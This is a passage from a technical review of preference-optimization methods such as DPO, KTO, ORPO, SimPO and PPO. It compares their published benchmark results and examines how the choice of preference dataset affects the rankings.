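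### KTO on human feedback

Ethayarajh and colleagues used human preferences for their first comparison. They mixed HH-RLHF with OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and SHP, which ranks Reddit answers by users' votes. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the answers the dataset would have supplied for SFT.

When SFT came first, KTO and DPO did about equally well at every size from 1B to 30B parameters. When preference training started directly from the pretrained model, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7B and 30B, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Part of the gap on Llama probably arose because, without SFT, the DPO models produced much longer answers and sometimes invented whole conversations. Most developers run SFT first, so they should see a smaller gap.

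Ethayarajh and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant alone. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's own in 65.2% of cases, against 60.0% for DPO. Each figure had a margin of error of nearly four points, so the difference was not significant. Human raters preferred KTO's answer to the dataset's in 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62.1%, a significant difference. The raters skipped prompts that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding. GPT-4 agreed with only about two-thirds of the individual human verdicts.

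The KTO paper also tested the method on unpaired data, the kind it was designed for. Keeping only one answer per prompt removed 72% of the OpenAssistant training data, and KTO still scored 63.1% with GPT-4 as judge. On Llama 7B, KTO stayed ahead of DPO after 90% of the good examples were discarded and the weight on the rest was raised about thirteenfold. These results support using KTO where a developer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, regardless of how it ranks on paired data.

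Ethayarajh and colleagues took the SFT model behind Zephyr, an open chat model built on Mistral 7B, and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback. They reported the following scores.

| Test | SFT only | DPO | ORPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 36.5 | 53.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 52.6 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 31.2 |
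| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 6.4 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

KTO beats DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K but trails it by 5.3 on TydiQA, so a different choice of tests could have led to a very different overall conclusion. Favourable tuning is unlikely to explain KTO's wins, because Ethayarajh and colleagues by default ran every method at DPO's usual learning rate, although they recommend a rate two to ten times higher for KTO.

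*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* attributes its results to noise in the preference data. It expects DPO to do better when preferences contain few errors and contradictions, and KTO to do better otherwise. It argues that most public human datasets mix the views of many people who disagree, and that AI labels such as UltraFeedback's can be inconsistent too. This explains KTO's success on both kinds of data, but not which real dataset would be clean enough for DPO to outperform KTO. The paper concludes that no single loss is best everywhere, which is a more modest claim than the one later papers took from it.

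### ORPO on human and AI labels

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne) came closest to directly testing whether a result carries over to another dataset. It trained the same three very small OPT models on HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback, and compared ORPO with the same other methods on each. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same dataset as the models being compared, picked the better of two answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that ORPO won against DPO.

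| Starting model | HH-RLHF (human labels) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT 350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| OPT 1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO lost to DPO on both datasets with the smallest model, roughly tied on both with the middle one, and won on both with the largest. Switching datasets changed the size of the win by as much as 13 points, but not the winner. This is modest evidence that a ranking of two losses can hold when the labels come from people instead of GPT-4. The evidence is only modest because the judge was trained on the same labels as the models it judged. A high win rate therefore shows that a model fits that dataset's preferences, but a person might still like its answers less.

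With larger models, Hong and colleagues used only UltraFeedback, and the DPO baselines were weak. On Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, ORPO scored 6.35% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 0.78%, barely above the SFT score of 0.11%. On Llama-2 7B, the outputs after SFT and DPO were too poor to evaluate. Hong and colleagues took these results as support for ORPO, which learns quickly from limited data, but they could as easily mean that the DPO run had gone wrong.

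Zephyr is a better comparison, because its developers had successfully trained Mistral 7B with DPO on the same dataset. Zephyr scored 10.99% on AlpacaEval 2 and ORPO scored 11.33% on the same base model, each with an uncertainty of about one point. Training ORPO on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback raised its score to 12.20%. This gain was more than twice ORPO's lead over Zephyr, but both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

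### SimPO's four settings

Meng and colleagues ran the broadest of the four comparisons, and other researchers have reused its numbers. They used two model families and two kinds of starting model. In the Base settings, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on UltraChat, a public set of dialogues, and trained it on the usual UltraFeedback pairs. In the Instruct settings, they started from the chat models that Mistral and Meta had released, whose training data are not public.

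The Instruct settings kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced its answers and labels, to bring the training pairs closer to what the models themselves write. Mistral and Llama each wrote their own answers, so the four settings use three different sets of pairs, all called UltraFeedback.

Changing the answers in the preference data can affect results more than changing the loss. *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (Jang, 2024) introduced a loss that relies more on the reference model for pairs that the reference model already ranks well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with this loss had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 34.1% with the original pairs and 43.6% with the regenerated ones. This 9.5-point difference is larger than SimPO's lead over DPO in any of the four settings.

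The next table gives Meng and colleagues' main results for the five losses. Each cell lists the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in percent.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
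| IPO | 11.8 / 7.5 | 20.3 / 16.2 | 14.4 / 17.8 | 35.6 / 30.5 |
| KTO | 13.1 / 5.6 | 24.5 / 17.9 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 33.1 / 26.4 |
| ORPO | 14.7 / 7.0 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 28.5 / 25.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO is first and DPO second in every column, with SimPO ahead by 3.8 to 6.4 points. These results suggest that a team already using DPO would raise its score by switching to SimPO and lower it by switching to any of the other three, with either original or regenerated answers.

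The ranking of the other three losses changes with the model family. On Mistral, ORPO is level with KTO or ahead of it, and IPO is last. On Llama-3, IPO leads, KTO follows and ORPO is last. Within each family, the order is the same on original and regenerated answers, apart from a tie between KTO and ORPO on Mistral-Instruct. The rank correlation is 0.6 between Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Base, which share preference pairs, and 1.0 between Llama-3-Base and Llama-3-Instruct, which don't. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the answers drove the ranking, but it isn't a clean test of the data's effect because the starting models also differ between the Base and Instruct settings.

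SimPO also ranks first among the usual five losses on Arena-Hard, but different losses beat DPO there. ORPO and KTO beat it on Mistral-Instruct, and IPO beats it on Llama-3-Base. CPO, which is not one of the five, scored 22.6% on Mistral-Instruct, above SimPO's 21.0%. CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favors longer answers. MT-Bench scores hardly differ between the methods. On Llama-3-Instruct, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, all five losses scored between 6.8 and 7.0, and the starting model scored 6.9.

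### One recipe, two orders

The SimPO paper was also an early outside test of KTO and ORPO, and its results did not support their reported advantages over DPO. Meng and colleagues tuned each baseline, reported its best result, and found that many variants had no advantage over plain DPO. The conflict with the KTO paper is clearest in the Mistral-Base setting, where they used nearly the same recipe as Ethayarajh and colleagues. Both teams started with Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat, trained it on UltraFeedback, and reported a win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

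| Loss | Win rate in the KTO paper | Win rate in the SimPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| DPO | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| KTO | 12.5% | 9.1% |
| ORPO | 5.0% | 12.2% |

The starting models score almost the same, but the order after training is KTO, DPO, ORPO in one paper and DPO, ORPO, KTO in the other, a rank correlation of −0.5. ORPO makes the model worse in the first column and doubles its score in the second. Both papers used the same preference dataset, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the hyperparameters, the length of training or the judge's prompt (Ethayarajh and colleagues had the judge reason before each verdict). When two teams using different datasets get different rankings, that is therefore weak evidence that the data caused the difference.

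Meng and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on human feedback, so this table does not test KTO's results on OpenAssistant or ORPO's on HH-RLHF. Later comparisons on other data are a better test of those results. Independent studies have since re-ranked SimPO, which came first here, and other methods on UltraFeedback using different models and benchmarks.

### Which part of SimPO wins

Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's length normalization and its constant $\gamma$ in turn and measured the length-controlled win rate again.

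| Version | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ set to 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO, for comparison | 15.1% | 26.8% |

Without length normalization, SimPO falls below DPO in both settings, and the trained model tends to produce long, repetitive answers. SimPO still beats DPO when $\gamma$ is removed. Most of its lead therefore depends on length normalization, as the theory would suggest.

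DPO has no length normalization, but it beats the version of SimPO without it. DPO's reference model seems to partly correct for length. Longer answers tend to start with lower total probability under both the trained model and the reference model, and taking the ratio cancels some of that effect. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability per token after training. It was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

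Another of their results also suggests that length matters. Of the eight rival methods, only R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, beat plain DPO on the length-controlled measure, and it did so in three of the four settings. It had no clear advantage on the raw win rate. SimPO beat DPO on both measures, so the correction for length can't explain all of SimPO's success.

*RainbowPO* (2024) takes the idea of separate components further and combines improvements from several variants in one method. It tunes settings greedily, searching only those that matter most as each component is added to the loss. Each component is credited with what it adds to those already in place, so adding them in another order could divide the credit differently. One component changes the training data instead of the loss. Where a reward model's scores are available, the method can build new pairs from the dataset's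 prompts by rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and selecting among them by score. Any gain from that step comes from better data, even though it appears under the algorithm's name.

### How an order is inherited

Later papers often repeat the original results as background. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies KTO to image generators, states that language models trained with KTO outperformed those trained with DPO. *MDPO* (2025), on mathematical reasoning, describes SimPO as significantly better than DPO and other variants. Both state the result without naming the dataset it came from. The two claims are also hard to reconcile, because KTO scored below DPO on the length-controlled measure in the experiments behind the SimPO claim.

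Some papers also reuse scores from earlier papers. Jang compared MIPO with DPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO, and took the AlpacaEval 2 scores for KTO and ORPO from Meng and colleagues. He trained his own models with DPO and SimPO, but reported the published score wherever his own was lower. He reported published scores for both methods in both settings that the two papers share, which implies that his own score was lower in all four cases.

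This practice is fair to the older methods in that MIPO has to beat their best known results, but it also keeps the older methods in the same order. Suppose Jang's runs on Mistral-Base had given DPO 14% and SimPO 13%. His table would still have shown the published figures, 15.1% and 21.4%, and would have seemed to confirm SimPO's lead even though his runs had failed to reproduce it. These two papers therefore count as only one piece of evidence that SimPO beats DPO.

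Jang's paper has one new combination of model and data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs, for which he had no earlier results to copy. He reported results only for DPO and MIPO there, so it adds nothing to the ranking of KTO, ORPO and SimPO. DPO scored 25.1%, slightly below the 26.0% that Meng and colleagues had measured for the model before any preference training, and MIPO scored 34.1%.

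Papers that introduce new losses still compare them with the same family of DPO variants. *InSPO* (2025), for example, reports consistent improvements over a range of DPO-type baselines. Such a result is evidence about the new loss, but it adds to the evidence on how the older losses rank only if someone retrained them with settings chosen for the dataset used.

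## Experiments that change the preference data and keep the algorithm

Some researchers have kept the loss fixed and varied the preference data, whereas most papers that introduced DPO variants did the reverse. Developers often say that the choice of data matters more than the choice of algorithm, and these experiments are the main evidence for that claim. The broadest of them also compared two algorithms on several datasets, so we can use its results to test the claim.

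### Fourteen datasets under DPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from the SFT version of Tulu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO separately on each of 14 preference datasets. They evaluated the models on 11 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks into six categories (factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following) and averaged the category scores. The starting model scored 56.8.

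Three of the sources are new here. PRM800k pairs a correct solution to a math problem with an incorrect one, AlpacaFarm has one version with human labels and another with GPT-4 labels, and Capybara consists of synthetic conversations. SHP-2 adds StackExchange votes to the Reddit votes in SHP.

| Dataset | Kind | Pairs | Instruction-following | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, mean of GPT-4's aspect scores | synthetic | 60,908 | 52.8 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
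| UltraFeedback, GPT-4's overall score | synthetic | 60,908 | 51.1 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | synthetic | 180,099 | 47.8 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | human | 158,530 | 45.4 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | human | 9,270 | 45.2 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | web | 500,000 | 44.6 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| Orca pairs | synthetic | 12,859 | 46.2 | 90.5 | 57.2 |
| Capybara | synthetic | 7,563 | 46.1 | 91.5 | 57.2 |
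| SHP-2 | web | 500,000 | 45.6 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | human | 6,949 | 43.4 | 91.9 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | synthetic | 19,465 | 46.3 | 89.5 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | human | 9,686 | 44.5 | 90.7 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | human | 20,465 | 50.8 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | human | 34,269 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |

The averages span 9.5 points, but without the two Chatbot Arena sets they run only from 56.2 to 61.0. Training on those sets cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 for one and 58.1 for the other, probably because the site's visitors tend to prefer more toxic answers. Replacing those two scores with the starting model's 91.8 brings the sets' averages to 58.8 and 57.2 and moves the 2023 edition up to fourth place. On instruction-following, the two sets come third and fourth, just behind the two versions of UltraFeedback.

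Eight of the 14 datasets score between 56.9 and 58.1, and the starting model, with no preference training, is 0.1 points below that range. UltraFeedback is the main outlier, and Ivison and colleagues attribute its high score to its separate ratings for each aspect of an answer. The two UltraFeedback rows give some support for this. They differ only in which of GPT-4's scores were used to pick the chosen and rejected answers, and the version using aspect scores did 0.7 points better.

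Dataset size could also explain some of these gaps. Ivison and colleagues trained for three passes over each dataset, so the SHP-2 run used about 72 times as many pairs as the PRM800k run. For a later experiment, they cut three of the larger datasets to UltraFeedback's size, and scores fell from 57.8 to 56.7 for StackExchange, from 59.2 to 58.4 for Nectar and from 58.1 to 57.8 for HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback's own score fell to between 57.3 and 58.1 in three subsets of 10,000 pairs, about level with HelpSteer, which has 9,270. Each subset contained answers from only about a third of the original models, so the subsets were less varied as well as smaller. Even so, UltraFeedback's lead may come as much from its number of decent pairs as from their quality.

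The hyperparameters may also have helped UltraFeedback's results. Ivison and colleagues tuned DPO's learning rate and $\beta$ on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then used the same values for the other datasets. A dataset with noisier or more predictable labels might have needed a different $\beta$.

### DPO against PPO on five of them

Ivison and colleagues next trained the same starting model with PPO on five of the datasets. For each dataset, they trained PPO's reward model on the same labeled pairs that DPO used and took PPO's prompts from that dataset.

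| Dataset | DPO, average | PPO, average | PPO's lead | DPO, truthfulness | PPO, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 | 58.5 | 55.8 |

PPO has the higher average score on all five, with a mean lead of 0.7 points. Ivison and colleagues report the difference as significant, and a paired t-test on the five leads in the table gives a p-value of about 0.04. Much of the gain is in coding and reasoning. PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their steps on a reasoning problem, which may explain part of the gain. But with a reward model as large as the trained model, PPO took three days on UltraFeedback using a large cluster of Google's TPU chips,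 while DPO took nine hours.

We can divide the variation among the ten averages into a part that belongs to the dataset, a part that belongs to the algorithm and a remainder. Write $y_{ij}$ for the score on dataset $i$ with algorithm $j$, $\bar y_i$ for the dataset's mean over both algorithms, $\bar y_j$ for the algorithm's mean over the five datasets and $\bar y$ for the mean of all ten scores. Then

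$$y_{ij} - \bar y = (\bar y_i - \bar y) + (\bar y_j - \bar y) + e_{ij}$$

The overall mean is 58.06. PPO on UltraFeedback is 4.14 above it, of which 3.54 comes from UltraFeedback, 0.34 from PPO and the remaining 0.26 from the particular combination. The squares of these parts, summed over all ten cells, are 43.1 for the dataset, 1.2 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the remainder, or 96%, 3% and 1% of the variation. The remainder is usually called the interaction, but with one run per cell it also includes chance variation.

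The same calculation gives very different answers in some of the categories.

| Score | Dataset | Algorithm | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six categories | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Instruction-following | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Safety | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| Truthfulness | 88% | 5% | 8% |
| Reasoning | 52% | 12% | 35% |
| Coding | 43% | 37% | 20% |

For coding performance, the choice between DPO and PPO mattered almost as much as the choice among these five datasets. The 96% comes from averaging categories where PPO does better than DPO with categories where it does worse, which makes the algorithms look more alike than they are.

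### A large effect of data is not an unstable ranking

Whether a ranking carries over to another dataset depends on the interaction between dataset and method, which can't be inferred from the size of the dataset's own effect. If a bad dataset lowered every method's score by 20 points, the dataset would account for close to 100% of the variation, but the methods would stay in the same order. In the table of averages, the dataset accounts for most of the variation, and PPO still beats DPO on all five datasets.

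PPO leads on truthfulness by 2.2 points on UltraFeedback but trails by 2.0 to 8.0 points on the other four datasets, so a recommendation of PPO for truthfulness based only on UltraFeedback would have been wrong for all four. PPO's lead on the overall average is also larger on UltraFeedback, at 1.2 points, than on the other four datasets, where it averages 0.55.

The datasets rank in the same order under DPO and PPO: UltraFeedback, Nectar, HH-RLHF, StackExchange, Chatbot Arena. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a developer can pick data first and an algorithm afterwards, because the shared order depends on the safety tests, which pull Chatbot Arena down to last place under both algorithms. Without safety in the average, Chatbot Arena comes second under DPO and third under PPO, and DPO beats PPO on it by 0.9 points.

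### From two algorithms to many variants

Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, concluded more broadly in the *RLHF roundup* issue of his newsletter, Interconnects, that DPO variants normally differ less than popular datasets do. He noted that a popular training library already offered seven loss functions for DPO alone, and said that readers have to infer this finding from the paper. By his summary, DPO on HH-RLHF improved the starting model by 1.3 points, changing the data to UltraFeedback added 2.9 more, and changing the algorithm to PPO added another 1.2.

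Comparing 2.9 with 1.2 is fair for these two particular upgrades, but it doesn't establish the general claim. Ivison and colleagues picked the five datasets partly because they differ, taking the best from each kind of source, then adding the second-best overall and Chatbot Arena. They also chose UltraFeedback as the better data after seeing the results of 14 runs, but had only two algorithms to choose from. The best of 14 options will usually beat a typical one by more than the better of two beats the worse, even if both sets of options vary equally.

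The average gap between pairs of datasets is a fairer measure than the full range of 9.5 points, which greatly exaggerates the effect of data. Over all pairs of the 14 datasets, the average gap under DPO is 2.5 points, or 1.6 without the Chatbot Arena sets. The average gap between DPO and PPO is 0.7 points, so data still matters more than the algorithm on this measure, but by a factor of two or three.

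Chance is hard to rule out because Ivison and colleagues did not repeat these runs with different random seeds. An appendix reports an average of 61.7 for the PPO set-up used on UltraFeedback, half a point below the 62.2 in the main comparison. That gap is larger than PPO's lead on HH-RLHF or Nectar, so if it reflects ordinary variation between runs, those leads could be due to chance. Variation of that size would not change UltraFeedback's rank among the datasets.

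The study trained no DPO variants, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. It covered only plain DPO because two earlier comparisons had found that the variants performed largely alike. The 3% difference it reports is therefore between DPO and PPO. The differences between DPO and IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO could be smaller, because all five methods learn from a fixed dataset, but they could also be larger.

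Their text also contradicts their table for Llama 3 8B. The text describes DPO as the better method, but the table has PPO ahead, at 64.9 against 64.1, and at 65.8 with a larger reward model. The error is probably in the text, because it presents the result as the same trend as before. Lambert did write, though, that PPO had been less successful on base models other than Llama 2.

Later papers tend to repeat the claim about data in general terms. For instance, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) states that alignment results are highly sensitive to the quality and distribution of preference data, but the work it cites for this is about small, carefully chosen datasets for supervised fine-tuning.

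### Five newer datasets on eight models

UltraFeedback ranked first in the 2024 comparison, but the Tulu 3 mixture did not exist yet. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the two with three other open datasets. They trained eight models with DPO, using the same training settings, and averaged scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction-following, mathematics and code. One of the datasets, a mixture of pairs from several sources, is called ORPO after the loss, but they used it only as training data for DPO.

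| Dataset | Size | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Places over all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | | 50.1 | 56.6 | |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 272,898 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 | always 1st |
| ORPO mixture | 44,218 pairs | 52.1 | 58.5 | 2nd to 5th |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | 51.4 | 58.4 | 2nd or 3rd |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | 50.4 | 57.0 | 3rd to 5th |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 4th or 5th |

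The Tulu 3 mixture ranks first on every model from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The ORPO mixture's rank varies much more. It beats UltraFeedback on the two models in the table, but on SmolLM-3-3B it comes last and leaves the model slightly worse than before training. So even with the algorithm fixed, a ranking of datasets made on one or two models may not hold on others.

No dataset was best on every test either. On Llama, Code-Preference-Pairs raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, the best result of the five, but lowered the score on a science test from 55.0 to 45.1. UltraFeedback slightly lowered Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 72.5 to 71.6, while the Tulu 3 mixture raised it to 80.4. On Qwen, UltraFeedback raised the IFEval score by almost eight points. Testing only UltraFeedback on Llama would therefore understate how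 much preference training can improve instruction following.

The Tulu 3 mixture is more than four times the size of UltraFeedback and already contains many of its prompts. Its lead of 2.6 points on Llama and 1.2 on Qwen could come from better pairs, more pairs, or a wider range of tasks. Size can't fully explain the results, because the ORPO mixture is smaller than UltraFeedback and still beats it on both models. But the experiment didn't include a version of the Tulu 3 mixture cut to UltraFeedback's size, so we can't separate these explanations.

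Djuhera and colleagues built their own dataset, UltraMix, by using a language model to rate the quality of every prompt and a reward model to score both answers. They kept only pairs with a good prompt and a high-scoring chosen answer that also scored above the rejected one. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from the Tulu 3 mixture. It is 30% smaller than that mixture, but all eight models scored higher when trained on it, with 56.0 against 54.0 for Llama and 62.1 against 59.6 for Qwen.

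This is good evidence that removing bad pairs can work better than keeping all of them, but the size of the gain is less certain. The first version, with 170,000 pairs, beat the Tulu 3 mixture by only 0.2 points on Llama. Djuhera and colleagues then added pairs to strengthen the skills where benchmark scores had dropped, mainly code, mathematics and instruction-following, and tested on the same benchmarks. In effect they tuned the data to the benchmarks, much as a researcher tunes a new loss by trying several settings and reporting the best. The lead on six further models shows that the recipe wasn't fitted to Llama and Qwen, but they tested those models on the same 14 benchmarks.

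In the four general datasets, the reward model's preference matched the recorded label on only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes, and others are near-ties with no right answer. But if many are labeling errors, the theory predicts that KTO should do relatively well on these datasets. Djuhera and colleagues also filtered HelpSteer3, a newer edition. Keeping only the pairs on which the reward model matched the label raised the average by 0.7 points on Llama and 0.4 on Qwen. Keeping only pairs with a large difference in reward lowered it by 1.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen.

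Some datasets have far more predictable labels. *DCRM* (2025), which also keeps DPO fixed and varies the data, describes a type of dataset in which the stronger model's answer is always the chosen one. The theory favours IPO on such data, but neither study trained with IPO or KTO. Djuhera and colleagues used only DPO partly because, in their view, what counts as good data depends heavily on the training method. If they are right, their ranking of datasets may not hold for the variants.

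### How good the chosen answers are

We can't learn which property of the preference pairs matters by comparing whole datasets. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the chosen and rejected answers separately and averaged each result over three random seeds.

They began with a formula for the model that minimizes DPO's loss. Let $\pi_w(y|x)$ be how often answer $y$ appears as the chosen answer to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y|x)$ how often it appears as the rejected one. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws, the best model is

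$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose one answer is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, and another is equally common in both. With $\beta = 1$, training doubles the first answer's odds relative to the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the best model reproduces the chosen answers, so its quality equals theirs. Pan and colleagues argue from this case that the chosen answers set a ceiling on the model's quality, but the formula gives no such exact limit for other values of $\beta$.

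The experiments started from the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B. A reward model ranked five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and each preference pair combined two answers of different ranks. The next table gives the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model scored 12.7%.

| Best answer chosen, with this one rejected | Win rate | Worst answer rejected, with this one chosen | Win rate |
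|---|---|---|---|
| High | 33.6% | Low | 25.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | Medium | 26.7% |
| Low | 34.5% | High | 30.9% |
| Worst | 36.5% | Best | 36.5% |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while making the rejected answer worse raised it by 2.9. On prompts from OpenAssistant, the gains were 5.7 and 1.3 points.

Better chosen answers usually widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, so Pan and colleagues also varied the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical. Widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the chosen answers at roughly the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7. The source of the rejected answers also mattered somewhat. Mixing in 10% of rejected answers from the model itself raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

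These results seem to conflict with those of Ivison and colleagues, who found that the strength of the models writing the answers hardly matters. In their 10,000-pair subsets of UltraFeedback, training on answers from the strongest models gave an average score of 57.3, and training on answers from the weakest gave 57.5. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Pan and colleagues found large effects on AlpacaEval 2, but improving the chosen answers changed their mathematics scores much less, by 0.7 points in one comparison and 2.8 in the other. Ivison and colleagues also changed both answers in each pair, so the strong models' answers appeared as both chosen and rejected. By Pan and colleagues' formula, training does not boost an answer style that is equally common among chosen and rejected answers, however good it is.

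Pan and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to a comparison of losses. They kept the best answers as the chosen ones and drew the rejected answers from the model as it trained. Their theory predicts that DPO then behaves almost like SFT on the chosen answers. When $\beta$ is small, DPO gives every pair nearly the same weight, so each update pushes the chosen answer up and a random sample of the model's own output down by the same amount. The downward pushes cancel out on average, because the model samples each answer in proportion to its probability and the probabilities must sum to one. This leaves the upward push on the chosen answers, as in SFT, and a weak pull towards the reference model.

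The experiment agreed closely with the theory. On UltraFeedback prompts, SFT alone scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 37.6%. On OpenAssistant prompts, they scored 18.7% and 19.0%. They differed by less than a point on the other four benchmarks. Using SFT instead of DPO changed the AlpacaEval 2 score far less than changing the dataset did, although OpenAssistant also had only about a ninth as many prompts. If the two losses give such similar results when the chosen answers are much better than the model's own, ORPO's SFT term should do no harm on such data, and the ranking of the variants there may be mostly noise. The proof doesn't hold for ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed set of rejected answers.

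### Data and losses on the same scale

Meng and colleagues' results for SimPO seem to conflict with Lambert's claim that variants differ less than datasets. On AlpacaEval 2, the best and worst of the five losses in the SimPO paper were 9.7 to 16.2 points apart, depending on the starting model. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, which used the same measure, going from low-quality to the best chosen answers changed the score by 10.7 points. On this benchmark, the choice of loss therefore seems to matter about as much as a large change in data quality.

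The two sets of numbers come from different starting models and different teams, and the lowest-scoring loss in a table may rank last only because it had the worst settings. AlpacaEval 2 scores also depend heavily on style, which preference training changes easily. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, PPO's average lead over DPO was 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but 0.7 on the average of all six categories. Differences between algorithms look smaller on a broad average than on a chat benchmark, so measuring data on the former and losses on the latter understates the effect of data relative to the effect of the loss.

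## Experiments that compare the losses on other preference data

Testing whether a ranking carries over requires training the same losses on two datasets and comparing the orders. Few researchers have done this on data other than UltraFeedback, and the two largest attempts had different results. In one, which used human labels, the order of the direct methods changed a great deal between datasets. In the other, which gave every loss the same training stages and a wide hyperparameter search, most of the gaps between losses were too small to produce a stable order on any dataset.

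### Two datasets with human labels

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 alignment methods on TL;DR and HH-RLHF in more than 3,500 training runs. All runs used a version of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, that had already been fine-tuned for the task. Each method was tested with 27 combinations of three learning rates, three weights for the penalty on drifting from the starting model, and three values of one method-specific setting. A second 2B model, trained on human preferences, supplied the reward signal.

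Seven of the methods learn directly from preferences or single ratings, without reinforcement learning. They are DPO, IPO, KTO, SLiC and the less common EXO, DRO and GPO, the last of which is the general form of the family that Tang and colleagues described. A 7B Gemma model judged each trained model's answers against those of its starting model on 200 prompts, so a score of 50% means that training brought no improvement by this measure.

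| Method | TL;DR, win rate | Rank | HH-RLHF, win rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 1.5 | 69% | 1 |
| IPO | 69% | 1.5 | 51% | 5 |
| GPO | 64% | 3 | 49% | 6 |
| DRO | 61% | 4 | 58% | 3 |
| KTO | 57% | 5 | 59% | 2 |
| EXO | 51% | 6 | 48% | 7 |
| SLiC | 48% | 7 | 52% | 4 |

For the seven direct methods, the rank correlation between the two datasets is about 0.25 with the 7B reward model as judge and 0.23 with the 2B model. For the other 11 methods, which include PPO and several simpler forms of reinforcement learning, it is 0.90 with the 7B judge. The instability is therefore mostly among the direct methods, which the correlation of 0.71 for all 18 methods doesn't show.

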